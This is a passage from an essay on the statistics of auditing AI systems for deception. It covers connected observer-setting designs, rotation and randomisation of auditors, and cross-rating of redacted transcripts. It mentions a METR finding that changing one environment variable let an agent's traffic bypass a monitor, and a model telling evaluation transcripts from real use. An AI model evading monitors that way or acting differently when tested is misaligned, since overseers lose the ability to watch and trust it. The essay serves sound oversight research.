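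Kraemer and colleagues point out that the usual choice of informants breaks their rule. Parents are family members who see the child at home, while teachers and clinicians are outsiders who see the child elsewhere. In graph terms, these informants form two separate pieces.

An analyst could try to make such data usable by redefining perspective as male or female, so that mothers and teachers, who are mostly women, would share a perspective across two contexts. Kraemer and colleagues warned that this fails when the new categories don't suit the situation. A similar problem can arise in AI audits. If one firm sends a team to the sandbox and a different team to the internal tools, drawing both teams as a single point makes the two settings look connected. The estimate then depends on the two teams being equally strict, which nobody has checked.

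Their method of analysis doesn't carry over to a single AI system. They had reports on many children and used principal components, a technique that finds the weighted combinations of reports that vary most from child to child. If the informants are well chosen, the first combination measures the trait itself, and the next two reflect context and perspective. A single system provides no variation between subjects for the technique to use. The technique also works with each informant's deviations from that informant's own average, so it discards any constant tendency to score high or low. That tendency is the main thing to measure when an analyst wants to know whether auditors are stricter than users.

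### How the layout affects precision

A connected graph guarantees an answer only with unlimited data. With limited data, the precision of the answer also depends on how the lines are arranged, and it can be calculated by treating the graph as an electrical circuit. If each line is a wire with resistance *s*²/*n*, where *n* is the number of scores in that cell and *s* is the standard deviation of a single score, then the variance of the estimated difference between two settings is the effective resistance between their points. This is the resistance of the whole circuit to a battery connected at those two points. Bailey and Cameron set out the result for designs of this kind.

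The two rules for combining resistances have statistical counterparts. The resistances of wires in series add, just as variances add when an analyst compares two settings through a third. For wires in parallel, the reciprocals of the resistances add, which corresponds to averaging independent estimates with more weight on the more precise ones.

In the running example, suppose the auditors have scored 1,000 sandbox transcripts but only 100 from the public app. The two cells contribute variances of about 1.1 and 9.0 squared percentage points, so the 2-point setting effect has a standard error of √10.1, or about 3.2 points. Scoring another 99,000 sandbox transcripts would lower this only to 3.0, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the public app. Scoring 900 more from the app instead would lower it to 1.4. The auditors would need about 4,000 transcripts in each cell to lower it to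 0.7, which would make a 2-point effect fairly clear.

The estimate of the setting effect comes entirely from observers who have seen more than one setting. Users have seen only one, so their reports help to show how strict users are but add nothing to this estimate, however many reports there are.

The choice of layout matters more as the number of settings grows. Take four settings, *s* = 1 and a budget of 1,600 scores, divided equally among the filled cells:

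| Design | Observers | Filled cells | Scores per cell | Smallest standard error between two settings | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each observer covers two neighbouring settings | 3 | 6 | 267 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Shared setting: each observer covers the public app and one other setting | 3 | 6 | 267 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Ring: a chain whose ends a fourth observer joins | 4 | 8 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
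| Hub: one observer covers all four settings | 1 | 4 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Full crossing: every observer covers all four settings | 4 | 16 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the chain, the route from one end to the other runs through all six cells. Each has a variance of 1/267, so the six sum to 0.0225, which gives a standard error of 0.15. With the hub, the route between any two settings runs through two cells, each with a variance of 1/400, so the standard error is √0.005, or 0.07. In the full crossing, each observer alone would give a standard error of 0.14, and averaging four observers halves it to 0.07.

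The chain would need 4.5 times as many scores to compare its two end settings as precisely as the hub does, and this disadvantage grows with the chain's length. For *N* scores in all, the standard error between the ends of a chain of *C* settings is 2(*C* − 1)*s*/√*N*, compared with *s*√(2*C*/*N*) for a hub. With ten settings and the same 1,600 scores, the standard error is 0.45 for the chain and 0.11 for the hub.

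Often no observer can cover every setting, perhaps because the company won't let outsiders into its internal tools. Bailey and Cameron work out the best layouts when each observer covers just two. If there is one fewer observer than settings, the average variance is lowest when all the observers share one setting. If the numbers are equal, a ring is best for up to eight settings. For nine or more, it is better to connect three or four settings in a small loop and attach all the others to one setting in that loop. Bailey and Cameron recall that this result was quite shocking to statisticians, who were used to giving every treatment about the same number of observations.

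In the table, the hub looks as good as full crossing, and it's much easier to organise. But it relies entirely on one observer's bias staying the same across settings, and its data can't be used to check that, because the additive model will fit the averages in its four cells perfectly, whatever they are. Kline (2024), in *Firm Wage Effects*, makes the same point about any graph without loops. Each filled cell beyond *C* + *O* − 1 provides one check on additivity. The hub, the chain and the shared setting have none, the ring has one, and the full crossing has nine.

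These figures hold only if the scores in a cell are independent. If 400 scores come from 20 long sessions, and the system either deceives throughout a session or not at all, the cell's effective sample size is closer to 20 than 400. The analyst should use the smaller number when comparing layouts.

### Thin links in data on workers and firms

Labour economists have worked with much larger graphs of this kind. A firm's average wage may be high because the firm pays generously, or because it hires people who would earn well anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999) separated the two for over a million French workers and more than 500,000 firms in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*. Their model treats the logarithm of a wage as the sum of a worker effect, a firm effect, the effects of measured characteristics such as experience, and noise. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) explain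 in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* that the estimates depend on people who change jobs. If nobody joins or leaves a firm during the study, the two explanations for its wages can't be separated.

The French graph had 141,552 pieces. The largest held 84% of the workers but only 64% of the firms, and nearly all the others consisted of one or two firms with one or two workers. The data covered one French worker in 25, so the sample presumably missed many of the moves that would have linked those firms.

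Economists usually keep the largest piece and drop the rest, but firms within that piece may still be only weakly linked. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, measured the consequences for 11,945 elementary school teachers in North Carolina. In their graph, a line joins two teachers if at least one pupil has had both. The graph is connected, but few teachers change schools, so only a few lines connect large parts of it.

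A common approximation for the variance of a teacher's estimated effect uses only the number of links that teacher has, as if the effects of the linked teachers were already known. In the North Carolina data, the true variance was on average 2.5 times as large, so the approximate standard errors were about 40% too small. For 365 occupations in a British household survey, where people often switched occupations, the true variance was only 3% larger than the approximation.

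Jochmans and Weidner summarise the difference with λ₂, an eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the graph. It is zero if the graph is in pieces and small if cutting a few lines would split it. It was 0.0039 for the teachers and 0.3289 for the occupations. In a study with four settings, the analyst can calculate the effective resistances directly, but with dozens of settings, λ₂ is a quick way to spot a bottleneck.

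More years of data on the same teachers would not automatically help, since comparisons between schools depend on teachers who move.

Thin links can also bias some results, even when each separate estimate is unbiased. Noise adds to the true variation in effects, so the estimates are more spread out than the effects themselves. In wage data from the Veneto region of Italy, correcting for this reduced the standard deviation of firm effects from 18.9 to 15.5 log points (roughly, per cent). The same noise would distort a ranking of twenty deployment settings, and the settings at the top and bottom would often be those with the thinnest links.

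The estimated correlation between observer effects and setting effects is more biased. If noise in a thin link makes a setting look 3 points worse than it is, the observers who report only on that setting will look 3 points more lenient than they are. Across many settings, these paired errors would make it look as if lenient observers tend to work where the system behaves badly. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a demonstration with German wage data in which the correlation between worker and firm effects was low or negative with a random tenth of the workers, but clearly positive with all of them. Bonhomme and colleagues recommend that any new study discard some of its movers at random and check whether the estimate drifts. The estimated difference between two particular settings does not have this bias, though it may be very noisy.

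*Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) proposes dealing with thin links by pulling every worker and firm effect towards the overall average. This makes the estimates less noisy, and the method can use the whole graph instead of only its largest piece. But where two pieces have no link, the split between observer and setting effects comes from the assumed distribution of the effects, as it would with any other prior.

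A link can also disappear. Kline reports that when economists used two periods of the Italian data, 43% of the firms in the largest piece depended on a single worker's move, so removing that worker would have cut the firm off. In a design with the minimum of *C* + *O* − 1 cells, losing any cell splits the design. That is a realistic risk, because a company can end an auditor's access or a provider can withdraw a judge model halfway through a study, as happened to Sunkavalli. An organiser can test for it before work starts by deleting each planned cell in turn, then each observer, and rerunning the search for separate pieces after each deletion. The hub fails if its one observer leaves. The ring survives the loss of any one cell or any one observer, though losing an observer turns it back into a chain.

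## Rotating and randomly assigning observers across settings

An organiser who can still decide who reports on what has two remedies for a nested design. Rotation moves the same observer through several settings, which creates the overlap that connects them. Random assignment places each observer in one setting by lottery, which creates no overlap, so the data still can't show whether a particular sandbox auditor is stricter than a particular public-app auditor. It makes the two groups' biases equal only on average across all possible draws.

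Rotation and random assignment both need observers who could work in more than one setting. Randomly assigning professional auditors to settings can't make them comparable with members of the public, who weren't part of the randomization. In practice, the eligible observers will be auditors, paid panels of users or monitoring models.

### The precision of random assignment

Suppose an organiser randomly assigns *m* observers to each of two settings, and each observer scores *n* transcripts. The observers' biases have a standard deviation of *t*, and scores by any one observer in one setting have a standard deviation of *s*. The average for a setting then includes the average bias of its *m* observers, with variance *t*²/*m*, and chance variation between transcripts, with variance *s*²/(*mn*). The estimated setting effect is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is

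$$2\left(\frac{t^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{mn}\right)$$

An observer who works in both settings brings the same bias to both under additivity. It cancels, which leaves a variance of 2*s*²/*n*. Here is the comparison for *t* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and *n* = 100:

| Design | Observers | Transcripts scored | Standard error of the setting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly assigned observer per setting | 2 | 200 | 0.72 |
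| Ten randomly assigned observers per setting | 20 | 2,000 | 0.23 |
| Twenty-six randomly assigned observers per setting | 52 | 5,200 | 0.14 |
| One observer who covers both settings | 1 | 200 | 0.14 |

A single observer who covers both settings does as well as 52 observers who each cover one. Reading more transcripts does little to close this gap, because *t*²/*m* does not depend on *n*. With one observer per setting, the standard error can't fall below 0.71, however many transcripts they read.

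The analyst also needs to know *t* to calculate these standard errors, but can't estimate it from the data with one observer per setting, because the only difference between observers is also the difference between settings. With two observers per setting, the analyst can estimate *t* very roughly from two comparisons, one in each setting. A 95% confidence interval for the setting effect would then typically extend about 2.2 units either way, compared with 1.0 if *t* were known. With ten observers per setting, the interval would extend about 0.5 units either way.

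Counting transcripts instead of observers understates this uncertainty. An analyst who treats the 1,000 scores in each setting as independent will get a standard error of 0.05, when the correct figure is 0.23. The uncertainty depends mostly on how many separate units the lottery assigned. Ten auditors who trained together at one firm probably share much of their bias, and if the lottery assigned the whole firm to the sandbox, *m* is 1.

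Random assignment has one advantage over rotation in that observers don't carry habits from one setting into another. It is also the only option when each observer can work in just one setting. But where both are possible, rotation needs far fewer people.

### Drawing up a rotation

The organiser first has to choose what to rotate, and it must be a unit that keeps the same bias when it moves between settings. An audit firm qualifies only if it sends the same people to each setting. For a monitoring model, the unit should include the model's version, its instructions and its threshold for raising a flag. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating every version of a judge model as a separate rater.

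If the analyst counts test prompts as part of the observer, the auditor should use the same prompts in every setting. Otherwise, the auditor should use the prompts that are normal in each setting.

Next comes the order of visits. If every auditor starts on the public app and moves to the sandbox a month later, any change during that month will look like a setting effect. A Latin square avoids this. It is a timetable in which every setting appears once in each row and once in each column:

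| Auditor | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public app | Audit sandbox | Internal tools |
| B | Audit sandbox | Internal tools | Public app |
| C | Internal tools | Public app | Audit sandbox |

The additive model now needs a period effect, π, for whatever changes everywhere from month to month:

$$y_{osp} = \mu + \beta_s + \gamma_o + \pi_p + \varepsilon_{osp}$$

Each setting's average includes every auditor once and every month once, so differences between auditors and between months cancel when the analyst compares two settings. The model estimates seven unknowns from nine figures, which leaves two degrees of freedom for checking the model. The organiser should draw lots to decide which auditor follows which row. Otherwise an auditor may start in the sandbox because they asked to, perhaps because they already suspected something about the system.

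With many settings, a full square takes too long and asks too much of each auditor. An incomplete block design sends each auditor to only some of the settings. In a balanced one, every pair of settings shares the same number of auditors. For example, seven auditors can cover seven settings with three visits each if they visit {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7} and {1,3,7}. Every pair of settings then shares exactly one auditor. This design fills 21 cells, the same number as three auditors who each visit all seven settings. It needs about 29% more scores than that complete design for the same precision, a modest increase given that each auditor makes three visits instead of seven.

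The last step is to have both auditors score material from the same days for a while whenever one replaces another in a setting. This shows how much of any jump in the scores comes from the change of auditor. Zhang and Esposito advise giving a fraction of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on every batch. In their data, scores of individual recordings had a standard deviation of 0.89, so two reviewers would each need to score about 160 recordings to estimate the gap between them with a standard error of 0.1. They would need fewer if both scored the same recordings, because the differences between recordings would cancel.

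### Learning, carry-over and drifting standards

A small example shows what varying the order achieves. Auditor A works on the public app and then in the sandbox, while auditor B does the reverse:

| Auditor | First month | Second month | Sandbox minus app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | App, 6% | Sandbox, 11% | +5 |
| B | Sandbox, 10% | App, 9% | +1 |

Auditor A's difference is the setting effect plus any change from the first month to the second. Auditor B's is the setting effect minus that change. The average of the two, 3 points, is the setting effect, and half the gap between them, 2 points, is the change over time. This change could come from the system, or from auditors who find more as they gain experience. The estimate of the setting effect is valid either way, provided the change affects both auditors and both settings equally. The analyst can't test that condition with these data, because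 there are four figures and four unknowns.

Carry-over is harder to remove. Suppose auditor B becomes more alert in the sandbox and then flags 4 points more on the app than she otherwise would have. Her app figure becomes 13% and her difference becomes −3, so the estimated setting effect falls from 3 points to 1. If auditor A's time on the app had raised his sandbox figure by the same 4 points, the two carry-overs would have cancelled out. In general, the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carry-overs.

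The three-auditor square above is weak in this respect because every auditor who comes to the sandbox from another setting comes from the public app. Adding three auditors who follow the three remaining orders solves the problem. Every setting then follows each of the others equally often, and the analyst can estimate the carry-over instead of assuming there is none. With four settings, four auditors are enough if the organiser picks a square with this same balance.

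Breaks between visits and discarding reports from an auditor's first days in a new setting also reduce carry-over. These measures help with moods and habits, but they don't remove knowledge. An auditor who discovered in the sandbox that a certain request makes the system fabricate records will remember it on the app a month later. If the analyst wants to compare responses to identical requests, a fixed set of prompts prevents such a discovery from changing the comparison. If the auditors are meant to explore freely, the analyst can look at the first month alone. Because nobody has moved yet, the first month of a randomised rotation is a random-assignment study without carry-over between settings. Its results are much noisier, but with enough auditors, a large disagreement between the first month and the full rotation would be a warning that carry-over has affected the full results.

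Varying the order doesn't remove drift that affects only some observers. One auditor may grow stricter while another gets tired and misses things. It helps to have each auditor return to the first setting. Suppose an auditor flags 4% on the app, 9% in the sandbox and then 8% back on the app. If the auditor's standards rose steadily, they rose by 4 points between the two app visits, and averaging those visits cancels the drift. The setting effect is then 9% minus the app average of 6%, or 3 points. A sudden change between two visits would not cancel.

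The interview data suggest that scheduling the rotation between software updates is not a reliable way to avoid changes over time. Most of the movement in Zhang and Esposito's main index happened between batches with no logged update to the live agent. They estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, the firm's uncertainty about the agent would be as large as the biggest change it saw around an update. This estimate is very rough (95% interval 1 to 21 weeks), but it is a reason to keep visits short and have auditors in all settings at the same time.

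### Overlapping reviewers of an interviewing agent

Zhang and Esposito's study of the agent that conducts video interviews for the recruitment firm micro1 is a good test of how much overlap helps in practice, although its "settings" are batches in time. The 2,611 recordings fall into 14 batches, roughly a fortnight apart, and Zhang and Esposito wanted to measure how the agent's reliability changed from one batch to another. Because each batch happened only once and in a fixed order, no rotation could have separated a shared drift in the reviewers' standards from a change in the agent. With settings that run in parallel, such a drift would affect all of them and cancel out when they were compared.

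The original reviewer, A, scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on, so both scored recordings in nine batches. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. All three used a form with nine families of items, such as latency (how long the agent takes to respond), freezes and conversation structure. The main index averages the nine families.

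The gap of 0.79 standard deviations between the reviewers was large enough to hide most of the agent's improvement. In the last complete batch, on 10 August, reviewer B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%), which lowered the raw average by 0.34 standard deviations. From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, while the average adjusted for reviewers rose by 0.48. Over the whole period from late March, the smoothed, adjusted index rose by 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

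The gap between the reviewers depended on what they were judging. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher on latency but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure. They also differed on speech pacing and audio quality, but largely agreed on freezes, interruptions and whether sound and picture were in sync. Zhang and Esposito attribute this to a difference between items that record an event, such as a frozen video, and items that require a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. They therefore estimate a separate path for each family of items. The same distinction probably applies to misconduct by AI systems. Two auditors should agree more easily on whether a model used someone else's password than on whether its answer was misleading.

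Nine shared batches also allowed a test of additivity, the assumption that reviewer B is harsher by the same amount every time, so that the gap between reviewers varies only by chance. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, and the test rejected a constant gap (Q = 19.0 with 8 degrees of freedom, p = 0.015). Zhang and Esposito still consider additivity a good approximation for changes over several months, since the gap always had the same sign and showed no trend, but they don't trust it for the level of any single batch. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment for reviewer B, rise by 0.124 standard deviations a month, similar to the 0.102 from the adjusted data.

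The results for the critical-failure flag, which covers problems such as lost data or a dropped session, look less reassuring because the gap between reviewers changed over time. In the first shared batch, reviewer B's flag rate was 7.2 percentage points below reviewer A's. From mid-July on, the two rates were within 0.6 points of each other. Estimates for single batches are noisy, but failures were also becoming rarer, and if a reviewer misses a fixed share of failures, the gap in percentage points shrinks as the failure rate falls. Correcting every batch by the average gap would adjust the early batches too little and the late ones too much.

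All of this assumes that neither reviewer got harder recordings within a batch. Randomly assigning each recording to a reviewer would guarantee that on average, and it takes almost no extra work.

Support tickets offered a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues on the same dashboard, and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. Both declines are consistent with the adjusted scores, which showed the agent improving, whereas the raw scores showed almost no change. But tickets come from users, who are also observers with biases. Only some candidates complain when an interview goes wrong, and the mix of candidates changed, with referrals falling from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. Zhang and Esposito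 use the tickets as evidence of the direction and rough size of the change, which seems right.

The firm also had a second setting, a staging channel where it tried out changes before release. One reviewer did almost all the scoring there. That reviewer's average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 before mid-May to a low of 3.9 in early summer, while impressions of the live agent stayed flat. Such a large fall within one reviewer's scores is good evidence that something went wrong on the staging channel. The nine-family index barely changed, so correcting it for reviewer severity would not have revealed the problem.

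### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Random assignment can also stop those under scrutiny from choosing their own observer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, conducted with the state regulator. About half the plants continued as before, while the rest had to use an auditor the researchers chose at random.

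Independent engineering colleges remeasured pollution at a sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

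Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned them. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the colleges' measurements, gives a difference in the same direction but is less certain, at 0.15 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10.

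These results suggest that rotation doesn't solve the whole problem. Much of the auditors' leniency seems to have come from their arrangement with the plant, and it disappeared when the same firm worked under a different one. An additive model can't remove a bias that varies by setting in this way. Someone auditing an AI system could likewise be more lenient in a setting where the developer pays them than in one where a regulator does.

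The trial can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself, because three other things changed at the same time. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants in the old system reported paying. The auditors also knew that the colleges were checking a random 20% of their readings. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that pay had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise that change. They doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. For example, a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples may still make up the readings.

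Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Each plant chose the replacement firm, however, and false reporting was widespread despite this rotation.

### Rotating the auditors of AI companies

Proposals to rotate AI auditors mostly aim at independence, as in Gujarat, rather than measurement. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss requiring evaluators to rotate between successive reviews of a company so that they don't grow too close to its staff and soften their findings. They point to similar requirements in nuclear power, banking supervision and financial auditing.

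This kind of rotation can make the measurement problem worse when one evaluator replaces another with no overlap. The issue will soon be practical, since Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. If a company changed auditors every few years, its reports would have a break in comparability at each change, unless the outgoing and incoming auditors both audited at least one of the same years.

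Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators lose familiarity when they rotate. New evaluators have to learn each developer's systems, and some problems are visible only to people who already know those systems. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found that changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. METR called some of the weaknesses it found "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who spends two weeks in each setting might miss all of these weaknesses, and the setting with the most complicated software would then look the safest.

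Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be present continuously, which seems hard to combine with rotation. But an organiser could keep one resident evaluator in each setting and have a visitor travel between settings, scoring a sample of the material each resident scores. The residents would still provide depth, and comparing their scores with the visitor's would show how strict each resident is. The visitor needs to know enough to judge a transcript, but doesn't need to find every weakness independently. Reviewer A played a similar part in the interview study by scoring some recordings in every batch.

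Security rules limit which observers can move between settings. Observers inside a company may have to pass vetting, use company laptops, accept an escort and leave their notes behind. Repeating this for every observer and setting would be slow, but the rules are much stricter in some settings than in others. Someone with clearance for the internal tools can usually test the public app too, whereas an outsider who tests the app can't use the internal tools without clearance. One cleared observer working in both settings is enough to link them. It is best to finish vetting before the rotation begins, so that delays don't force everyone to test the internal tools last.

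Randomly assigning organisations is less practical because there are too few of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialised evaluators of frontier AI safety employ only a few hundred people full-time. The AI Evaluator Forum, which these groups set up to agree on common standards, had eight founding members. With the figures used earlier, assigning four to each of two settings would give a standard error of 0.36, more than twice that of one organisation working in both. These groups also specialise. SecureBio assesses biological risks and Apollo Research mainly evaluates deception, so random assignment could easily send a group to a setting whose main risks it doesn't know how to assess.

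The bigger obstacle is that developers choose their own auditors. Adding observers reduces the chance imbalance from a lottery, but not the bias from this choice. Suppose a developer considers two candidates for every place in one setting and always picks the more lenient, while a lottery fills the places in the other. With *t* = 0.5, the first setting will look about 0.28 units better than it should, whether it has ten observers or a thousand. Bias can also arise without the developer deliberately choosing lenient observers. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on good relations with a developer for access to its future models, and may therefore feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings.

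Several writers want to take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers or a regulator-managed fund, but don't yet recommend one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to assess the risks accurately. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme. Companies would pay into a common fund, and its administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

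Kalkar and colleagues propose that the administrator choose evaluators by competence and, where several qualify, by transparent rotation or competitive selection. This should help with independence, but it won't necessarily make reports from different settings comparable. If the administrator sends the best investigators to the riskiest setting, which is sensible for finding problems, that setting will also tend to get the highest figures. Assigning qualified evaluators by lot would make the comparison fairer, and having one of them also evaluate a second setting would be better still. The proposed fund includes a protected reserve for replication and retesting that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto, which could pay for this second evaluation.

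## Scoring recorded transcripts from other settings

Observers who can't move between settings can often still score recorded transcripts from settings other than their own. This is called cross-rating, and it fills empty cells in the grid.

Take the original nested reports from the running example, and suppose the auditors now also score a random sample of public-chat transcripts and flag 9% as deceptive:

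| Observer | Public chat | Audit sandbox | Internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4% | no report | no report |
| Auditors | 9% | 12% | no report |
| Monitor | no report | no report | 7% |

On the public chat, the auditors flag 5 points more than the users. The auditors also flag 3 points more in the sandbox than on the public chat. If the auditors' bias is the same in both settings, 5 points of the original 8-point gap come from the difference in observers and 3 from the difference in settings.

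With 500 transcripts in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the setting effect is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{500}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. The setting effect could therefore be anywhere from −0.8 to 6.8 points, and the auditors may have found no real difference between the settings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point effect, they would need to score about 1,600 transcripts per cell.

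The 5-point observer effect is easier to measure because users and auditors can score the same transcripts. If each group scored a separate sample of 500, the margin of error would be 3.0 points. Suppose instead that both groups score the same 500, and both flag 15, only the auditors flag another 30, and only the users flag another 5. The rates are still 9% and 4%, but the margin falls to 2.3 points because differences between transcripts cancel. Double-scoring can't cancel those differences for the setting effect, because each session took place either on the public chat or in the sandbox, so comparing the two settings always means comparing different transcripts.

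The monitor still has no link to the other observers. Since it is a program, the company can run it on a copy of the sandbox transcripts at little cost. This would connect the whole grid without any internal log leaving the company.

### Preparing and assigning the transcripts

A cross-rating exercise has seven steps:

1. Draw transcripts at random from each setting's full log, including sessions nobody complained about.
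2. Redact private details, with the same tool and rules for every setting.
3. Remove cues to the source, such as model names, timestamps and distinctive formatting.
4. Mix the transcripts with recordings from the observers' own setting.
5. Assign transcripts to individual scorers at random.
6. Have the scorers work without knowing the source or anyone else's score.
7. Have both insiders (observers from the transcript's own setting) and outsiders score a share of the transcripts.

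The fourth step matters even though the auditors already have a figure for the sandbox, because that figure may come from live sessions, in which they saw more than a recording shows. If they flagged 12% of sandbox sessions live but would flag only 10% of the recordings, comparing 12% with 9% would make the setting effect look three times as large as it is. Giving each auditor recordings of a colleague's sessions also helps, since auditors may remember what they were looking for in their own.

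The most thorough recent example is *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which compared an AI system with 17 hearing specialists on 58 simulated cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. The researchers removed system prompts, names, timestamps and session data from the 116 transcripts, standardised the formatting and gave each transcript a random identifier. Two of four raters then scored each one. No rater scored a consultation they had conducted or saw the AI and human versions of a case one after the other. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale.

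Three raters scored consultations in both languages, but the fourth scored only Chinese ones, which weakened the comparison between languages. The fourth rater also gave the AI its largest lead. Overall, the AI led by 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English. Without the fourth rater, the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3, which roughly halved the difference between the languages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether this rater was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more. The same problem can arise in an audit if one scorer handles transcripts from only one setting.

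When transcripts have two scores, the analyst can also read the cases where the scores disagree. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents trying to persuade or deceive each other, an automated scorer flagged cases where one agent had changed its proposal, and human annotators confirmed only 38% of them. The researchers read 48 disagreements across the study and found that the scorer counted an offer to change the proposal at any point in the conversation, while the annotators stopped counting such offers once the other agent had rejected the proposal. A clearer question might have closed that gap, which extra annotators would not have done.

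### How far blinding can go

Scorers need some information about the setting to judge fairly. A doctor who doesn't know which tests a clinic can run may mark its staff down for not ordering them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a study in which Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave about half its clinicians an AI tool that warned them of possible errors. A panel of 108 physicians then scored the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The researchers told the physicians that the visits took place in Kenya and what resources were available, but not that some clinicians had used AI or that the study concerned an AI tool.

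Hiding a transcript's source is harder when one setting is a test environment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether full transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of the task, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. An organiser can delete timestamps but not the task itself, because there would then be nothing to score.

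Auditors who regularly read sandbox transcripts can probably recognise them, so the organiser should ask scorers to guess the source of each transcript after scoring it, and publish how often they were right. If they were nearly always right, the study wasn't blind, even if its protocol called for blinding.

### When redaction changes the score

Redaction will probably remove more from public-chat transcripts, which contain real people's details, than from sandbox transcripts, where most of the names and files are invented. Suppose the system gives a user one order number and later gives a different one to cover a mistake. If a redaction tool replaces both with the same placeholder, the auditor can't see the contradiction. The flag rate on the public chat then falls, which makes the setting effect look larger than it is.

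People also disagree about what to redact. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 85 participants with the researchers' own labels. Agreement was 89.4% on details that anyone should redact and 94.1% on text that was safe to keep, but only 47.7% on details whose sensitivity depended on context. If each setting's staff redacted their own logs, differences between redactors could be mistaken for differences in the system's behaviour.

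Evidence on how much useful information redaction destroys is mixed. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) had a small language model answer original and redacted versions of the same prompts, and judge models preferred the answer to the original about 75–80% of the time. *Redakto* (2026), which tests a different redaction tool, found that anonymised texts usually kept most of their usefulness. Neither result shows how redaction changes the rate at which auditors flag deception. An organiser can measure that effect by having staff with clearance score a sample of public-chat transcripts, with a randomly chosen half redacted.

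Replacing private details with realistic substitutes should damage the transcripts less than blanking them out. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) describes a workflow in which a language model checks the redactions in tutoring transcripts and writes plausible replacements, which researchers then review. For an audit, the replacements must also be consistent, so that two different order numbers in the original remain different.

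### More transcripts or more scorers

Two people who read the same transcript often disagree. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, 247 annotators scored 300 transcripts, and 53 of the transcripts went to two people. When the annotators saw only the conversation, the pairs agreed on 68% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.27. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. The physicians in the Penda study had training, worked examples and regular office hours for questions, but their kappas for whether a record contained an error were only 0.22 to 0.29.

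Averaging several scores for each transcript makes the result more reliable. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had about five crowd workers rate each of 200 stored conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between conversations. When they modelled how severely each worker rated, reliability was 0.12 to 0.30 for a single worker and 0.41 to 0.69 for the average of about five, depending on the quality rated. Without that adjustment, the estimate was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities.

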